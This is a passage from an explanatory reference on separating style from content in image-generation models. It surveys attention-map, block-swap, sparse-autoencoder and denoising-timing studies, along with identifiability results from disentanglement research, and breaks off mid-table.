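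The labels are also of different kinds. McMahon (2003) lists several uses of the word "style", some of them incompatible, including a historical period, an artistic movement, a stage in an artist's development and a set of formal characteristics found in many periods. The four test cases are a movement, a period, a technique and a regional publishing tradition, and one picture can belong to more than one. Picasso, for example, made Cubist guitars out of cut paper. A training rule that pushes apart pictures with different labels could separate them from other Cubist works or from other works in paper, depending on their label.

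### Are the disagreements about words?

The table shows what would count as style in each picture. The entries for the two learned definitions depend on the training data, and the entry for Wollheim refers to individual style.

| Definition | Cubist guitar | Baroque portrait | Paper-cut figure | Comic character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapiro | the relation of the planes, perhaps guitars as a motif | light against dark, depth | silhouette, flatness, cut edges | line, colour, usual proportions |
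| Goodman | the same, if the picture exemplifies or expresses it | lighting, dignity, perhaps the choice of sitters | flatness and edges, perhaps typical motifs | line and the noses that most characters have |
| Wollheim | what comes from the painter's own way of working | the painter's handling, not "Baroque" as such | the maker's habits, if there is one maker | the draughtsman's habits |
| Bilinear model | little of the fragmentation | lighting, if the faces line up | average colour, little of the cutting | colour, and the nose only with suitable measurements |
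| Gram matrix | facets and colours | brushwork and colours | flat red and hard edges | outlines and flat colour |
| Shared label | fragmentation, and guitars if they are common | lighting, and collars if they are common | silhouette, and any recurring motif | noses, and the character if he recurs |

Many of these disagreements are about what the word "style" should cover. Schapiro and Gatys' team could agree that a paper-cut has a connected silhouette and that a Gram matrix doesn't record it, and differ only on whether to count the silhouette as style. Art historians have been able to move on from the question to some extent. Elsner's *Style* (2003) describes style as the central concept of their discipline for nearly all of the twentieth century, a position it lost after the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers can't drop the question so easily, because the definition they choose changes the pictures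 their systems make.

But however we define style and content, some features can persist both when the character changes and when the artist changes. Suppose we collect other characters by the artist who drew the comic, and drawings of the original character by other artists. Black outlines might appear only in the first collection, making them a good candidate for style, while the waistcoat might appear only in the second, making it a good candidate for content. The nose would probably appear in both, so calling it only style or only content would ignore one of the comparisons.

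People can find out how many features behave like the nose by comparing pictures, and the answer will differ between styles. Flat colour in a comic is easy to apply to a new subject and to remove from the old one. The fragmentation of a Cubist guitar is harder to transfer or remove, because where the painter breaks the form depends on the form. Whether a learning system could discover a division between style and content without labels is a separate, mathematical question. For the paper-cut, the reference picture alone can't show whether the circle should be copied along with the red. Settling that requires other paper-cuts by the same maker, or a user who says which of the two they want.

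## Where inside the network are style and content handled?

If the model handled colour and shape in different parts of the network, a user could easily keep the red of the paper-cut and remove its circle by changing only the part that handles shape. Researchers have looked for a similar separation of style and content across the regions of a picture, the layers of the network, the features inside a layer and the steps of denoising. They mostly used words whose role seems clear, such as "giraffe" for content and "Picasso" for style, rather than nonsense strings.

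These methods support different kinds of conclusions. A part of the network that is active whenever a prompt names a style may produce that style or only respond to it. To show that it produces the style, a researcher has to change that part, keep everything else the same, including the seed, and check whether the picture's style changes.

| Method | What the researcher does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
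| Attention maps | records which regions give weight to which word | correlation |
| Prompt swaps by layer or block | gives some layers a different prompt | cause |
| Sparse autoencoders | finds features that are active with a style, then changes them | correlation at first, then cause |
| Prompt swaps by step | changes the prompt partway through denoising | cause |

### Attention maps

Summing a word's cross-attention weights over all layers and denoising steps produces a map of the image regions that drew on that word. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) used such maps in *The Cow of Rembrandt* to examine whether SDXL separates subjects from styles.

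The prompts combined 80 subjects from the object labels of COCO, a standard image collection, with 50 styles from the art site WikiArt (23 artists and 27 movements). Each combination went into four templates, such as "a … painting of a …" and "a … with … style", for a total of 16,000 prompts.

For each picture, they scaled the maps from 0 to 1 and kept the positions that reached 0.4, which left one region for the subject and one for the style. They measured the overlap of the two regions as

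IoU = positions in both regions / positions in at least one of them

Suppose "giraffe" covers 300 positions, "Cubism" covers 500, and they share 100. Together they cover 700, so the overlap is 100 / 700 = 0.14.

That number means little without knowing how much words usually overlap. The baseline is the average overlap of all pairs that combine either the subject or the style with one of the prompt's other words, such as "a" or "painting". The score is then

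Δ = baseline − overlap of subject and style

With a baseline of 0.40, the example gives Δ = 0.26. The score is positive when the subject and the style share less of the picture than other pairs of words do, and negative when they share more.

The average score was positive, and the difference was statistically significant at every threshold the team tried, but scores varied a lot between words. The table gives some of the highest and lowest averages.

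| Subject | Δ | Artist | Δ | Movement | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe | 0.43 | Dürer | 0.35 | New Realism | 0.39 |
| banana | 0.39 | Sargent | 0.33 | Rococo | 0.38 |
| bed | 0.04 | Kirchner | 0.09 | Expressionism | 0.09 |
| person | 0.03 | Rembrandt | −0.07 | Baroque | 0.07 |

Ferrara and colleagues write that figurative movements score higher than abstract ones, but the scores at either end of their range don't fit this well. Baroque painting is figurative and has the lowest score of any movement, while Minimalism, which is mostly abstract, is near the top at 0.35. They also observe that in pictures with high overlap, the subject tends to blend into its background. This may explain more, since subjects often blend into the dark backgrounds of Rembrandt and other Baroque painters.

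Two individual pictures reveal more than the averages. For "A cow with Rembrandt style", SDXL drew a cow wearing clothes, and the map for the style covered part of the clothing. For a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, it added a woman. In both cases the painter's name seems to have brought in some of his subject matter. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a subject that often appears in an artist's work can become part of what the model treats as his style. Goodman similarly counted some choices of subject as stylistic.

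"Rembrandt" had a clearly positive score with only one subject, "person". The team explains this by saying that Rembrandt painted many self-portraits, so his name attends strongly to faces. But if "person" also attended to the face, the overlap between the two words should rise and the score should fall, so the explanation works only if "person" attended to something else.

### Does low overlap mean good separation?

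The score is based on the idea that a model that separates style from content will use them in different regions of the image. This would make sense for two objects, but a style should also cover the object. For example, a Cubist giraffe needs facets on the giraffe as well as behind it.

If a giraffe fills 30% of the canvas, and the style affects the whole canvas while "giraffe" affects only the animal, the overlap is 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30. If the style affects only the background, the overlap is 0. An ordinary giraffe against a Cubist background therefore scores as better separated than a picture that is Cubist throughout. In the team's example of a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism, the map for the style mainly covers the area outside the giraffe, which they interpret as a sign of separation. The giraffe's 0.43 may be high because SDXL applies styles to giraffes incompletely.

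The overlap is also lower because words share each region's weight, so a region with most of its weight on "giraffe" has little left for "Cubism". The baseline corrects for this only partly, because a word such as "a" may not be affected in the same way by sharing the animal's region with "giraffe".

A style can also affect how the giraffe is drawn without attention to the style word. CLIP's vector for "giraffe" can contain some of the style if the style comes first, as in "a Cubist painting of a giraffe", but not if it comes later, as in "a giraffe in the Cubist style". The scores were stable across all four templates, which could mean that this vector carries little of the style or that attention maps don't register its effect. Replacing the vector for "giraffe" with one from a prompt without a style would show which is true.

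Li and colleagues' work on Qwen-Image showed that such maps are even harder to interpret in models with joint attention. The SDXL maps are useful for spotting odd cases like the clothed cow, but generating the picture again with the same seed and without "Rembrandt" in the prompt would give better evidence of whether the name caused the clothes.

### Layers and blocks

In 2023, Voynov and colleagues tested the roles of different layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net by giving them different prompts. The prompt for the coarse middle layers had the most influence on shape and subject, while the prompt for the finer outer layers had the most influence on colour and texture. They also adapted textual inversion to fit a separate vector for each layer, so that a pseudo-word could carry different information at different layers.

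In 2024, Frenkel and colleagues used the same idea for B-LoRA. They swapped prompts in the larger transformer blocks of SDXL and found one block that mainly affected content and one that mainly affected colour. They then trained LoRA weights for only these two blocks on a single picture. A user could load the content block's weights to keep the picture's subject, or the colour block's weights to copy its look.

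In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of search in FLUX, a diffusion transformer with 57 blocks. The first 19 blocks use separate matrices for text and image tokens, and the other 38 use the same matrices for both. FLUX revises its text vectors in every block, so the team couldn't just insert a second prompt halfway through. Instead, they ran the model once on each prompt and recorded the text vectors at every block. They then ran it a third time on the first prompt, but used the second prompt's vectors in the chosen blocks.

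The prompt pairs for content named different objects, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and those for style named different colours, such as "a photo of a red object" and "a photo of a blue object". Each set had ten pairs, with ten seeds per pair. A detection program checked for the second object, and a vision-language model checked for the second colour.

| Blocks that received the second prompt | Second object appeared | Second colour appeared |
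|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

This is causal evidence. Blocks 20–29 were enough to change the object without changing the colour, and blocks 30–57 were enough to change the colour without changing the object.

However, the test covers colour rather than style more broadly. By the working definition, the red of a red car is arguably part of what the picture shows. A Cubist guitar differs from an ordinary one mainly in its shapes, which the content blocks might control. The experiment gives no reason to expect that swapping "Cubist" for "Baroque" in blocks 30–57 alone would work 95% of the time.

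Yang and colleagues' experiment shows where the picture takes up the prompt's information, but the first 19 blocks may still do much to prepare that information. The researchers also conclude that these blocks matter little, because swapping the prompt there had no visible effect. In that test, however, the later blocks still received the first prompt's vectors and could overwrite any change. When the researchers swapped the prompt only in the later blocks, the first 19 blocks had already processed the second prompt's vectors in a separate run.

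The boundary was less clear when LoRA weights were trained on real pictures. With weights in blocks 20–29 only, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the weights from blocks 30, 31 and 32 in turn restored more of the subject each time, but also added more of the style. The team calls blocks 30 and 31 a semantic boundary, where content from the earlier blocks begins to mix with style. To let in less style, they halved the rank of the LoRA weights in those two blocks, which limits how many independent changes the weights can make, and doubled the scale of the changes to compensate.

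An object's colour and pattern are hard to separate from its identity. A zebra is barely recognisable without its stripes, so a system that handles colour and pattern in one set of blocks and identity in another has to handle the stripes partly in each.

Style and content appear to be handled more diffusely in an older U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) compared the model's response to prompts with and without a concept, for 12 objects and 12 styles. It measured the response in 128 attention heads, the parallel calculations inside the model's cross-attention layers. The five heads with the largest response supplied 22.3% of the total for objects and 18.0% for styles, compared with 3.9% if the response were spread evenly. This shows some specialisation, but more than 80% of the response to a style lay outside the top five heads. Heads in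 the middle of the network dominated for objects, while styles also relied on the upsampling half, which builds the picture back up to full size. These findings are correlational, because the team didn't test whether changing those heads changes the style.

*SteeringDiffusion* (2026) takes a compatible approach in Stable Diffusion 1.5, attaching its style controls to the middle and upsampling blocks and suppressing those controls during the early steps. This design choice doesn't show that the other blocks would have worked worse.

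The best place to intervene may also depend on the prompt. Prakash and colleagues trained small adjustments that add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo, and applied them to different parts of its U-Net. The downsampling blocks worked for the lion Simba, but the upsampling blocks worked best for the pirate Jack Sparrow. Spectacles aren't a style, and these are only two examples, but they are a reason to be cautious about assigning a block a fixed role after testing a few prompts.

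### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can handle style and content at the same time if it represents them as different patterns of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such patterns. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained a set of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each position of the picture, the layers they studied add 1,280 numbers to what the network already has there. The autoencoder describes these numbers as a sum:

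x ≈ b + z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + … + z_5120 f_5120

Here x is the list of 1,280 numbers, b is a constant, each f is a learned pattern of the same length, and each z is the strength of that pattern. Each pattern, together with its strength, is called a feature. The autoencoder has 5,120 features, but it keeps only 10 or 20 active at any position and sets the rest to zero. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for something specific, because the autoencoder can't use a little of every pattern.

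Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. Some features in Stable Diffusion were active only on particular objects, such as a plate or a face. Others were active fairly evenly across the picture, and Tinaz and colleagues think these represent its style, setting or mood. They found such features in every block and at every stage of denoising that they studied, which doesn't support the idea that the network handles style in a single place.

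So far the evidence is only a correlation. A feature that is active in paintings might respond to brushwork, gilt frames or the subjects painters prefer. To test causation, the researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of the feature's pattern f to the layer's numbers, or removing it, and generates the picture again from the same seed.

The list of features is also incomplete. In the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising, the autoencoders explained at most 57% of the variance in the numbers. Tinaz and colleagues therefore add the pattern directly to the original numbers, because replacing them with the autoencoder's version would lose the unexplained part.

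### Removing one style from a transformer

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether turning off one feature removes one style. It used two fast diffusion transformers (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt) and autoencoders with 18,432 features.

For each of ten styles, they chose the feature whose share of total activity was highest for that style compared with the other nine. Wherever the feature was active enough during generation, they multiplied its strength by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the style rather than just leaving the style out. They then checked whether a classifier still recognised the style. As a control, they applied the feature and settings for a different style.

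The team tried 15 kinds of autoencoder for each model. They selected the one that removed the target style most often while the classifiers still recognised at least 90% of the other styles and of ordinary objects. In SANA-Sprint, it removed the target style in 53.8% of pictures, against 3.5% for the control. In Nitro it was 44.0% against 1.2%. The classifiers had missed the style about as often when nobody intervened, so the wrong feature had practically no effect. (The team made this selection on the same data that it reports, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.)

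The averages hide very large differences between styles and between the two models.

| Style | Removed in SANA-Sprint | Removed in Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Pop art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Red and blue ink | 5% | 0% |

In SANA-Sprint, removing a mosaic took only a single feature but removing neon lines took more, and in Nitro nearly the reverse was true. A style like neon lines may depend on many features in one model and a single feature in the other. But the two autoencoders were of different types, so the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the image generators.

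More aggressive settings had side effects. One autoencoder for SANA-Sprint removed 89% of the target styles, but the classifiers then recognised only 52.6% of the other styles and 57.8% of the objects. Even the wrong feature removed the target style 49.5% of the time, which suggests that this autoencoder was damaging pictures in general. The version selected for Nitro removed pencil drawing well, but recognition of the nine other styles fell to 77.8%. Some of those styles, such as comic etching, also depend on drawn lines, so the feature may have represented line drawing in general.

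The effect of the selected versions on content is harder to judge, because Xu and colleagues measured object recognition with plain prompts that named no style. A feature for Van Gogh should hardly be active in an ordinary picture of a cat, and the intervention applies only where the feature is active. In SANA-Sprint, object recognition was exactly 92.5% for all ten styles, as one would expect if the intervention did almost nothing to these pictures. This measure doesn't show whether a Van Gogh cat remains the same cat after the intervention, which is the more important question. The team also showed pictures of successful removals, but counted a removal as successful even if the number of animals or the composition had changed.

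The classifier can also miss remaining traces of the target style. Some pictures that it no longer assigned to that style still had visible brushwork, mosaic structure or saturated colours from it.

Another of the team's experiments used features to change one part of a picture, such as turning a green dress red. In one example, doubling the strength of the edit brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in the picture. Across 1,000 cases, colours and textures were easier to change than an object's state or geometry, so colour may be fairly easy to separate from shape inside a transformer, even if a complete style is not.

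### Denoising steps

Every denoising step uses the same layers, but they might determine content in some steps and style in others. Tinaz and colleagues tested this by steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 during an early, middle or final stage, covering roughly the first 40% of denoising, the next 40% and the last 20%.

They tried to move ten kinds of object into a chosen quarter of the picture, where an object would land by chance 25% of the time. In a separate test with 1,000 prompts, they strengthened features for a cartoon look, for paintings, and for scenes with sea and sand. They counted an edit in this second test as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount. They also measured how different each edited picture looked from the original, with 0 meaning identical.

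| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the concept | Average gain in similarity | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Object positions could still change early on but were mostly fixed by the middle stage. The cartoon and painting features worked best in the middle stage, when they changed the picture's look but not its layout. Early on, the same kind of intervention rearranged the scene without producing the intended style, and at the end it altered only small textures.

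By the middle stage, the layout may be fixed while the identity of the objects in it can still change. When Tinaz and colleagues strengthened a feature for books in one corner at that stage, the large book in the scene stayed where it was, but a teacup in that corner turned into a book.

The failure to change style at the early stage is less certain than the success in changing layout. The team trained a separate autoencoder for each stage, so the middle stage's cartoon feature doesn't exist in the others. In its place, they used the early feature whose associated words were most similar. That feature may have been a poor match, especially as early features were less distinct. The measure of success is also lenient, because a random change would increase the similarity about half the time. And the words that describe each feature come from labels for things a program found in the pictures,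 so a higher similarity could partly reflect a change of subject.

### Does style come early or late?

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started each picture with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched during denoising to a version with one added concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the picture. By repeating this with the switch at different steps, they tested how late a concept can be added and still appear.

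One study tested about 800 descriptions in five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early in the generation process. A person's age and gender could be added later, and accessories later still. In SDXL, adding an accessory worked half the time when the prompt was switched with about 41% of the process left. This suggests that style isn't set in the middle or later steps, since it should then have been possible to add style after that point.

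Much of the conflict comes from a difference between the two experiments. When Sammani and colleagues switch the prompt early, the new prompt stays in place until the end, so it also acts during the middle stage. Their result shows that the late steps alone are not enough to add a style, but not that the early steps add it. Tinaz and colleagues steer during one stage only, and they show that the middle stage can be enough, at least when they change the network's internal values directly and can choose how strongly to do so. A prompt has a more limited effect and may need more steps.

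The two studies also draw the boundary between "early" and "middle" differently. If a style prompt has to arrive with at least 60% of the process left, that would count as early in one study, but it is exactly where the middle stage begins in the other.

The studies also used different styles. Sammani and colleagues tested broad categories, such as sketch, painting and realistic photograph. Turning a photograph into a sketch removes the background and replaces surfaces with lines, so it changes the composition as well as the look. A slight cartoon look requires fewer of these changes and might be easier to add later.

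Bandara and colleagues made measurements that fit both results. At each of 30 steps, they recorded how much the output of cross-attention changed when a prompt included a concept. The table gives the steps by which half and 90% of this change had accumulated.

| Model | Concept | Half of the signal | 90% of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | objects | 6.3 | 18.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | styles | 8.7 | 22.4 |
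| SDXL | objects | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| SDXL | styles | 9.9 | 23.2 |

The signal for style lasts longer than the signal for objects, but half of it still arrives within the first third of the process. A prompt that names the style only after that point misses much of the effect, while an intervention in the middle stage comes when the signal is still fairly strong. With 12 concepts in each group, the differences between objects and styles are about two standard errors, so the style signal probably lasts longer, but this is not certain. The only causal test of timing covered one type of unsafe content, so the result for style remains a correlation.

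One could compare the two intervention studies directly by naming the style in the prompt for only a few steps, say steps 6 to 10, and using the plain prompt before and after. Moving that window through the process would show which steps can add a style by themselves, and comparing each layout with the original would show how much the content changes. Earlier windows probably change it more. In 1,760 edits of various kinds, Sammani and colleagues found that the earlier they switched the prompt, the more clearly the new concept appeared and the less the picture resembled the original.

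### U-Nets and transformers compared

The block experiments found a broadly similar division in SDXL and FLUX, with some blocks mainly affecting the subject and others mainly affecting the colour. The reasons may differ. SDXL is a U-Net, whose layers work at different resolutions, so it makes sense that coarse layers determine the shapes and fine ones the texture. FLUX works at one resolution throughout, so its division must have another cause. Perhaps its later blocks handle colour because they are closer to the output. The two designs haven't had a comparable test on styles that involve more than colour.

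The order in which concepts become fixed was also similar across the five models Sammani and colleagues tested, two U-Nets and three transformers. But concepts had to be introduced earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which are transformers trained by flow matching, while PixArt-α, a transformer with ordinary diffusion training, behaved more like the U-Nets. The training method is therefore a better candidate explanation for the timing than the architecture, although the flow-matching models also differ from PixArt-α in other ways, such as using joint attention.

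Sparse autoencoders have found style features in both U-Nets and transformers, but the experiments differed. Tinaz and colleagues mostly added a style to a U-Net at different stages of denoising. Xu and colleagues removed styles from transformers that generate a picture in one or two steps, so there was no middle stage to test. They also tried their features for colours, materials and other details in the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. The features kept most of their intended effect, but changes outside the target region increased by about half in one comparison, so results from a fast model may underestimate the side effects in a slow one. Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to develop similar features because they learn from the same denoising task. The transformer results support this insofar as style features exist, but they don't yet establish the stage at which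 steering them works best.

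## Can a system learn the difference between style and content from images alone?

The researchers who looked for style inside SDXL and FLUX already knew which words named a style. A system that learns from uncaptioned pictures has no such words, so it would have to learn from the pictures alone that they vary both in what they show and in how they look. A short calculation shows why even unlimited data may not be enough for this.

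### Two descriptions of the same pictures

Suppose two numbers determine every picture in a collection of pelicans. The warmth of the colours, s, is the style, and the size of the bird, c, is the content. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They are also independent, so the warmth of a picture gives no clue to the size of its bird. Now define two new numbers:

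u = (s + c) / √2

v = (s − c) / √2

The variables u and v each have a variance of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, which for normal variables built this way means they are independent. So u and v are independent standard normals, just like s and c. They contain the same information as s and c, since s = (u + v) / √2 and c = (u − v) / √2. One program could draw pelicans from s and c, and another could draw them from u and v by first converting these back to s and c. Both programs would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

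A user would notice the difference, because raising u by 1 raises s and c by 0.71 each, which makes the picture warmer and the bird larger at the same time. But nobody could tell from the pictures alone which program made them, however many pictures they had. Other mixtures of s and c work just as well, so infinitely many programs are possible. A person would pick s and c immediately, but only because people already think of colour and size as separate.

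### The general result

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem isn't limited to bell curves. Take any two or more independent factors z_1, …, z_d, with density

p(z) = p(z_1) · p(z_2) · … · p(z_d)

There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z:

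∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

The proof reduces the general case to the pelican example. It replaces each factor with its percentile, converts the percentiles into standard normal values, and rotates these so that each new value mixes all the old ones. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent standard normals, so reversing the first two steps gives factors with the original distribution. If some of the original factors describe style and the rest describe content, each new factor mixes both.

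The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also treats every possible image generator as equally plausible. A system with a built-in preference, or inductive bias, can still choose between the descriptions. For example, if the generator only adds up multiples of its factors, and the factors don't follow bell curves, linear independent component analysis can recover them. Locatello and colleagues therefore don't claim that the task is hopeless in practice, but the system needs a preference that fits how the pictures were actually made.

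Their experiments tested whether the preferences in common methods were good enough. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 training seeds and seven sets of simple pictures, such as toy shapes and rendered cars. Each model compressed a picture into ten numbers and reconstructed the picture from them, and a penalty during training encouraged the numbers to be independent. The team knew the true factors behind each picture, so it could score how well each model separated them.

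The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the training seed. A bad setting with a lucky seed could therefore score higher than a good setting with an unlucky one, and the team found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without knowing the true factors. Reusing the best setting from one data set hardly helped, since on a different data set with a different way of scoring, it matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

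*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different scores are not always consistent about what counts as separated. The models it tested are also tiny compared with current image generators, whose built-in preferences may be more helpful. Checking this would still require comparing the generators' factors with known ones.

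### What pairs of pictures add

Pairs of pictures can remove the ambiguity. Suppose each picture of a pelican is paired with a second one in which the bird is the same size but the colours are different. If the first picture has s = 1 and c = 0.2, and the second has s = −1 and c = 0.2, then u falls from 0.85 to −0.57 while c stays the same. A system that looks for a number that is constant within each pair can therefore reject u and accept c.

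Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. The first picture in a pair is x = f(c, s) and the second is x̃ = f(c̃, s̃), where c and s are now lists of numbers. They define content as the part that always stays the same within a pair, and style as the part that may change.

| Condition | In symbols |
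|---|---|
| Content never changes within a pair | c̃ = c |
| Every style factor sometimes changes | for each style factor l, some set A of changing factors includes l and has p(A) > 0 |
| A changing factor can take any value close to its old one | the density of s̃_A, given s_A, is smooth and positive in a region around s_A |
| Every combination of content and style can occur | p(c, s) is smooth, and positive almost everywhere |
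| A picture determines its own factors | f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse |

The system then trains an encoder g, a network that turns a picture into as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. The training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy, which is high when the encoder's outputs spread evenly over their range. The first term penalises any difference within a pair. By itself it would allow the encoder to give the same output for every picture, but the entropy term rules that out. The best strategy is to keep everything that stays constant within pairs and drop everything else. Any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum therefore satisfies

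g(x) = h(c)

for some invertible function h. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability. The output contains all of the content and none of the style, but it may scramble the content factors among themselves. The size and pose of a pelican might both affect every output, for instance, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to separate them from the colours.

Style and content don't have to be independent for a system to learn the difference between them. In a simulation with five factors of each kind, the encoder's output predicted the content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98) in every version tested. It predicted hardly any of the style (R² of 0.07) when style was independent of content, but most of it (0.80) when style depended on content. The higher score doesn't mean the method failed, because content alone can predict style that depends on it. If a painter always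 uses a certain blue for the sea, knowing that a picture shows the sea is enough to predict the blue.

### Recovering the style is harder

The theorem guarantees that a system can recover the content, c, but not the style, s. The system can describe the rest of the picture by either s or s + c, because each determines the picture when combined with c. Suppose it uses s + c and a user wants to copy the style of a large pelican (s = 1, c = 1) to a small one (c = −1). The system copies s + c = 2, so the small pelican gets s = 2 − (−1) = 3, and its colours are much warmer than the large one's.

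According to *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), earlier work excluded such mixtures by assuming that style and content are independent. That excludes s + c, because it tends to rise with c, but independence is a strong assumption about real pictures. Timilsina and colleagues point out that an object's lighting depends on its shape.

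Another proposed condition, which also works without pairs, is that a small change in content and a small change in style must alter the picture in perpendicular directions. In a row of four pixels, moving an edge might change the brightness by (1, −1, 0, 0), and making the whole picture brighter might change it by (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, so these changes are perpendicular. But a Cubist style also moves edges. If it changes the pixels by (1, −1, 1, 0), the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and the condition fails.

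Timilsina and colleagues prove that a system can still recover the content when the condition holds only approximately, but that the style it recovers may contain traces of content. This suggests that brightness and colour should be much easier to transfer cleanly than a style that changes shapes.

### Whoever chooses the pairs chooses the boundary

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested their theory on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. A coloured spotlight lit each object in front of a coloured background. The team trained the same kind of network several times, changing different factors within the pairs each time, and measured how well they could predict each property from its output. In the table, a perfect prediction scores 1, while a useless one scores 0 for the spotlight and background and about 0.14 for the kind of object.

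| What changed within each pair | Kind of object | Position of spotlight | Colour of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Positions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The background's colour counted as style when the pairs varied in colour and as content when they varied in position. The spotlight's position was content in the first case and style in the second. The network mostly learned the division between style and content that the researchers had built into the pairs, but it ignored the spotlight's colour even when only positions varied and that colour should have been content.

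Developers usually don't have access to the factors behind a picture, so they make pairs by editing a finished picture. These edits are less precise because, for example, rotating a picture also moves the object in it. When the team used only colour distortion, the score for the kind of object fell to 0.42, and when they used only small crops, it fell to 0.14. The network apparently encoded other features that survived the edits, rather than the object. Using both edits together brought the score back to 1.00.

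A system can learn from such pairs without labels, but someone has decided that colours may change and objects may not, which von Kügelgen and colleagues describe as arguably a weak form of supervision. CoTyle's developers did the opposite, keeping the style constant within pairs and changing the subject, so CoTyle's style counts as "content" under the theorem's definition. The mathematics is the same either way, and it doesn't show whether Goodman was right that a painter's choice of subject can be part of his style. Someone who agrees with him could pair pictures that share a painter's favourite subjects.

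Separate collections of pictures can replace pairs, but the choice of collections still determines what counts as style. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Timilsina and colleagues, 2024) defines content as what all the collections share, which must have the same distribution in each, and style as what differs between them. Its example uses one collection of male faces and one of female faces, which makes gender part of the style, although gender isn't a style in the ordinary sense. The paper shows that two collections can be enough if style and content are independent. This makes the method more practical, since an earlier result required 2d + 1 collections for d style factors, or 21 for ten factors.

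### Captions as the other half of a pair

Text-to-image models don't learn from images alone, because their training pictures come with captions. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to such pairs in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. In their model, the picture and the caption come from different processes:

picture = f_1(c, s, m_1)

caption = f_2(c, s̃, m_2)

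Content, c, is what the picture and the caption always share. Style is what they share only sometimes, so s̃ may differ from s. The last terms are details found only in the picture, such as the angle of a lamp that nobody mentions, and details found only in the caption, such as its phrasing. Under conditions much like those in the table above, a pair of encoders recovers the content as a block when trained to give similar outputs for matching pairs while spreading out their outputs overall. This training is an idealised version of CLIP's.

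One test of the theory used rendered objects with automatically written captions. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position. They also named its colour, but from a randomly chosen palette, so the same colour could have different names. The encoders kept shape and position well as long as they had at least three or four output numbers. They mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background's colour, which the captions never mentioned. When they had more output numbers than they needed, they also kept some of the object's colour, although it counts as style under the theory.

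This definition of content differs a lot from this reference's working definition. If captions reliably name the painter, the painter's look is part of what pictures and captions share, so CLIP should keep it as "content". If captions never mention brushwork, CLIP should drop it, or keep only as much as recognising the painter requires.

In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between properties that captions leave out and properties that captions sometimes get wrong. One of their examples is a large black cat whose caption calls it red and doesn't mention its size. If captions throughout the training data omit size and sometimes get colour wrong, only shape remains in the representation. The proof applies to an idealised training objective, which may not have the same best solution as the real one. Still,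 it suggests that the people who write captions, and the models that now write many of them, help determine what a text encoder can distinguish.

Varied captions could also help to separate style from content. *SmartCLIP* (2025) proves that a system can isolate a concept from the overlap between captions, even if no caption names that concept alone. For example, one picture might have the captions "a pelican on a pier" and "a watercolour of a pelican". Both mention the pelican, so the system can separate it from the watercolour style. This requires several captions per picture that overlap in the right places.

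### The painter who only painted women

Pairs and captions don't help if the training data lacks the one combination that matters. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures by two painters.

| | Women | Boats |
|---|---|---|
| Painter A | 400 | 0 |
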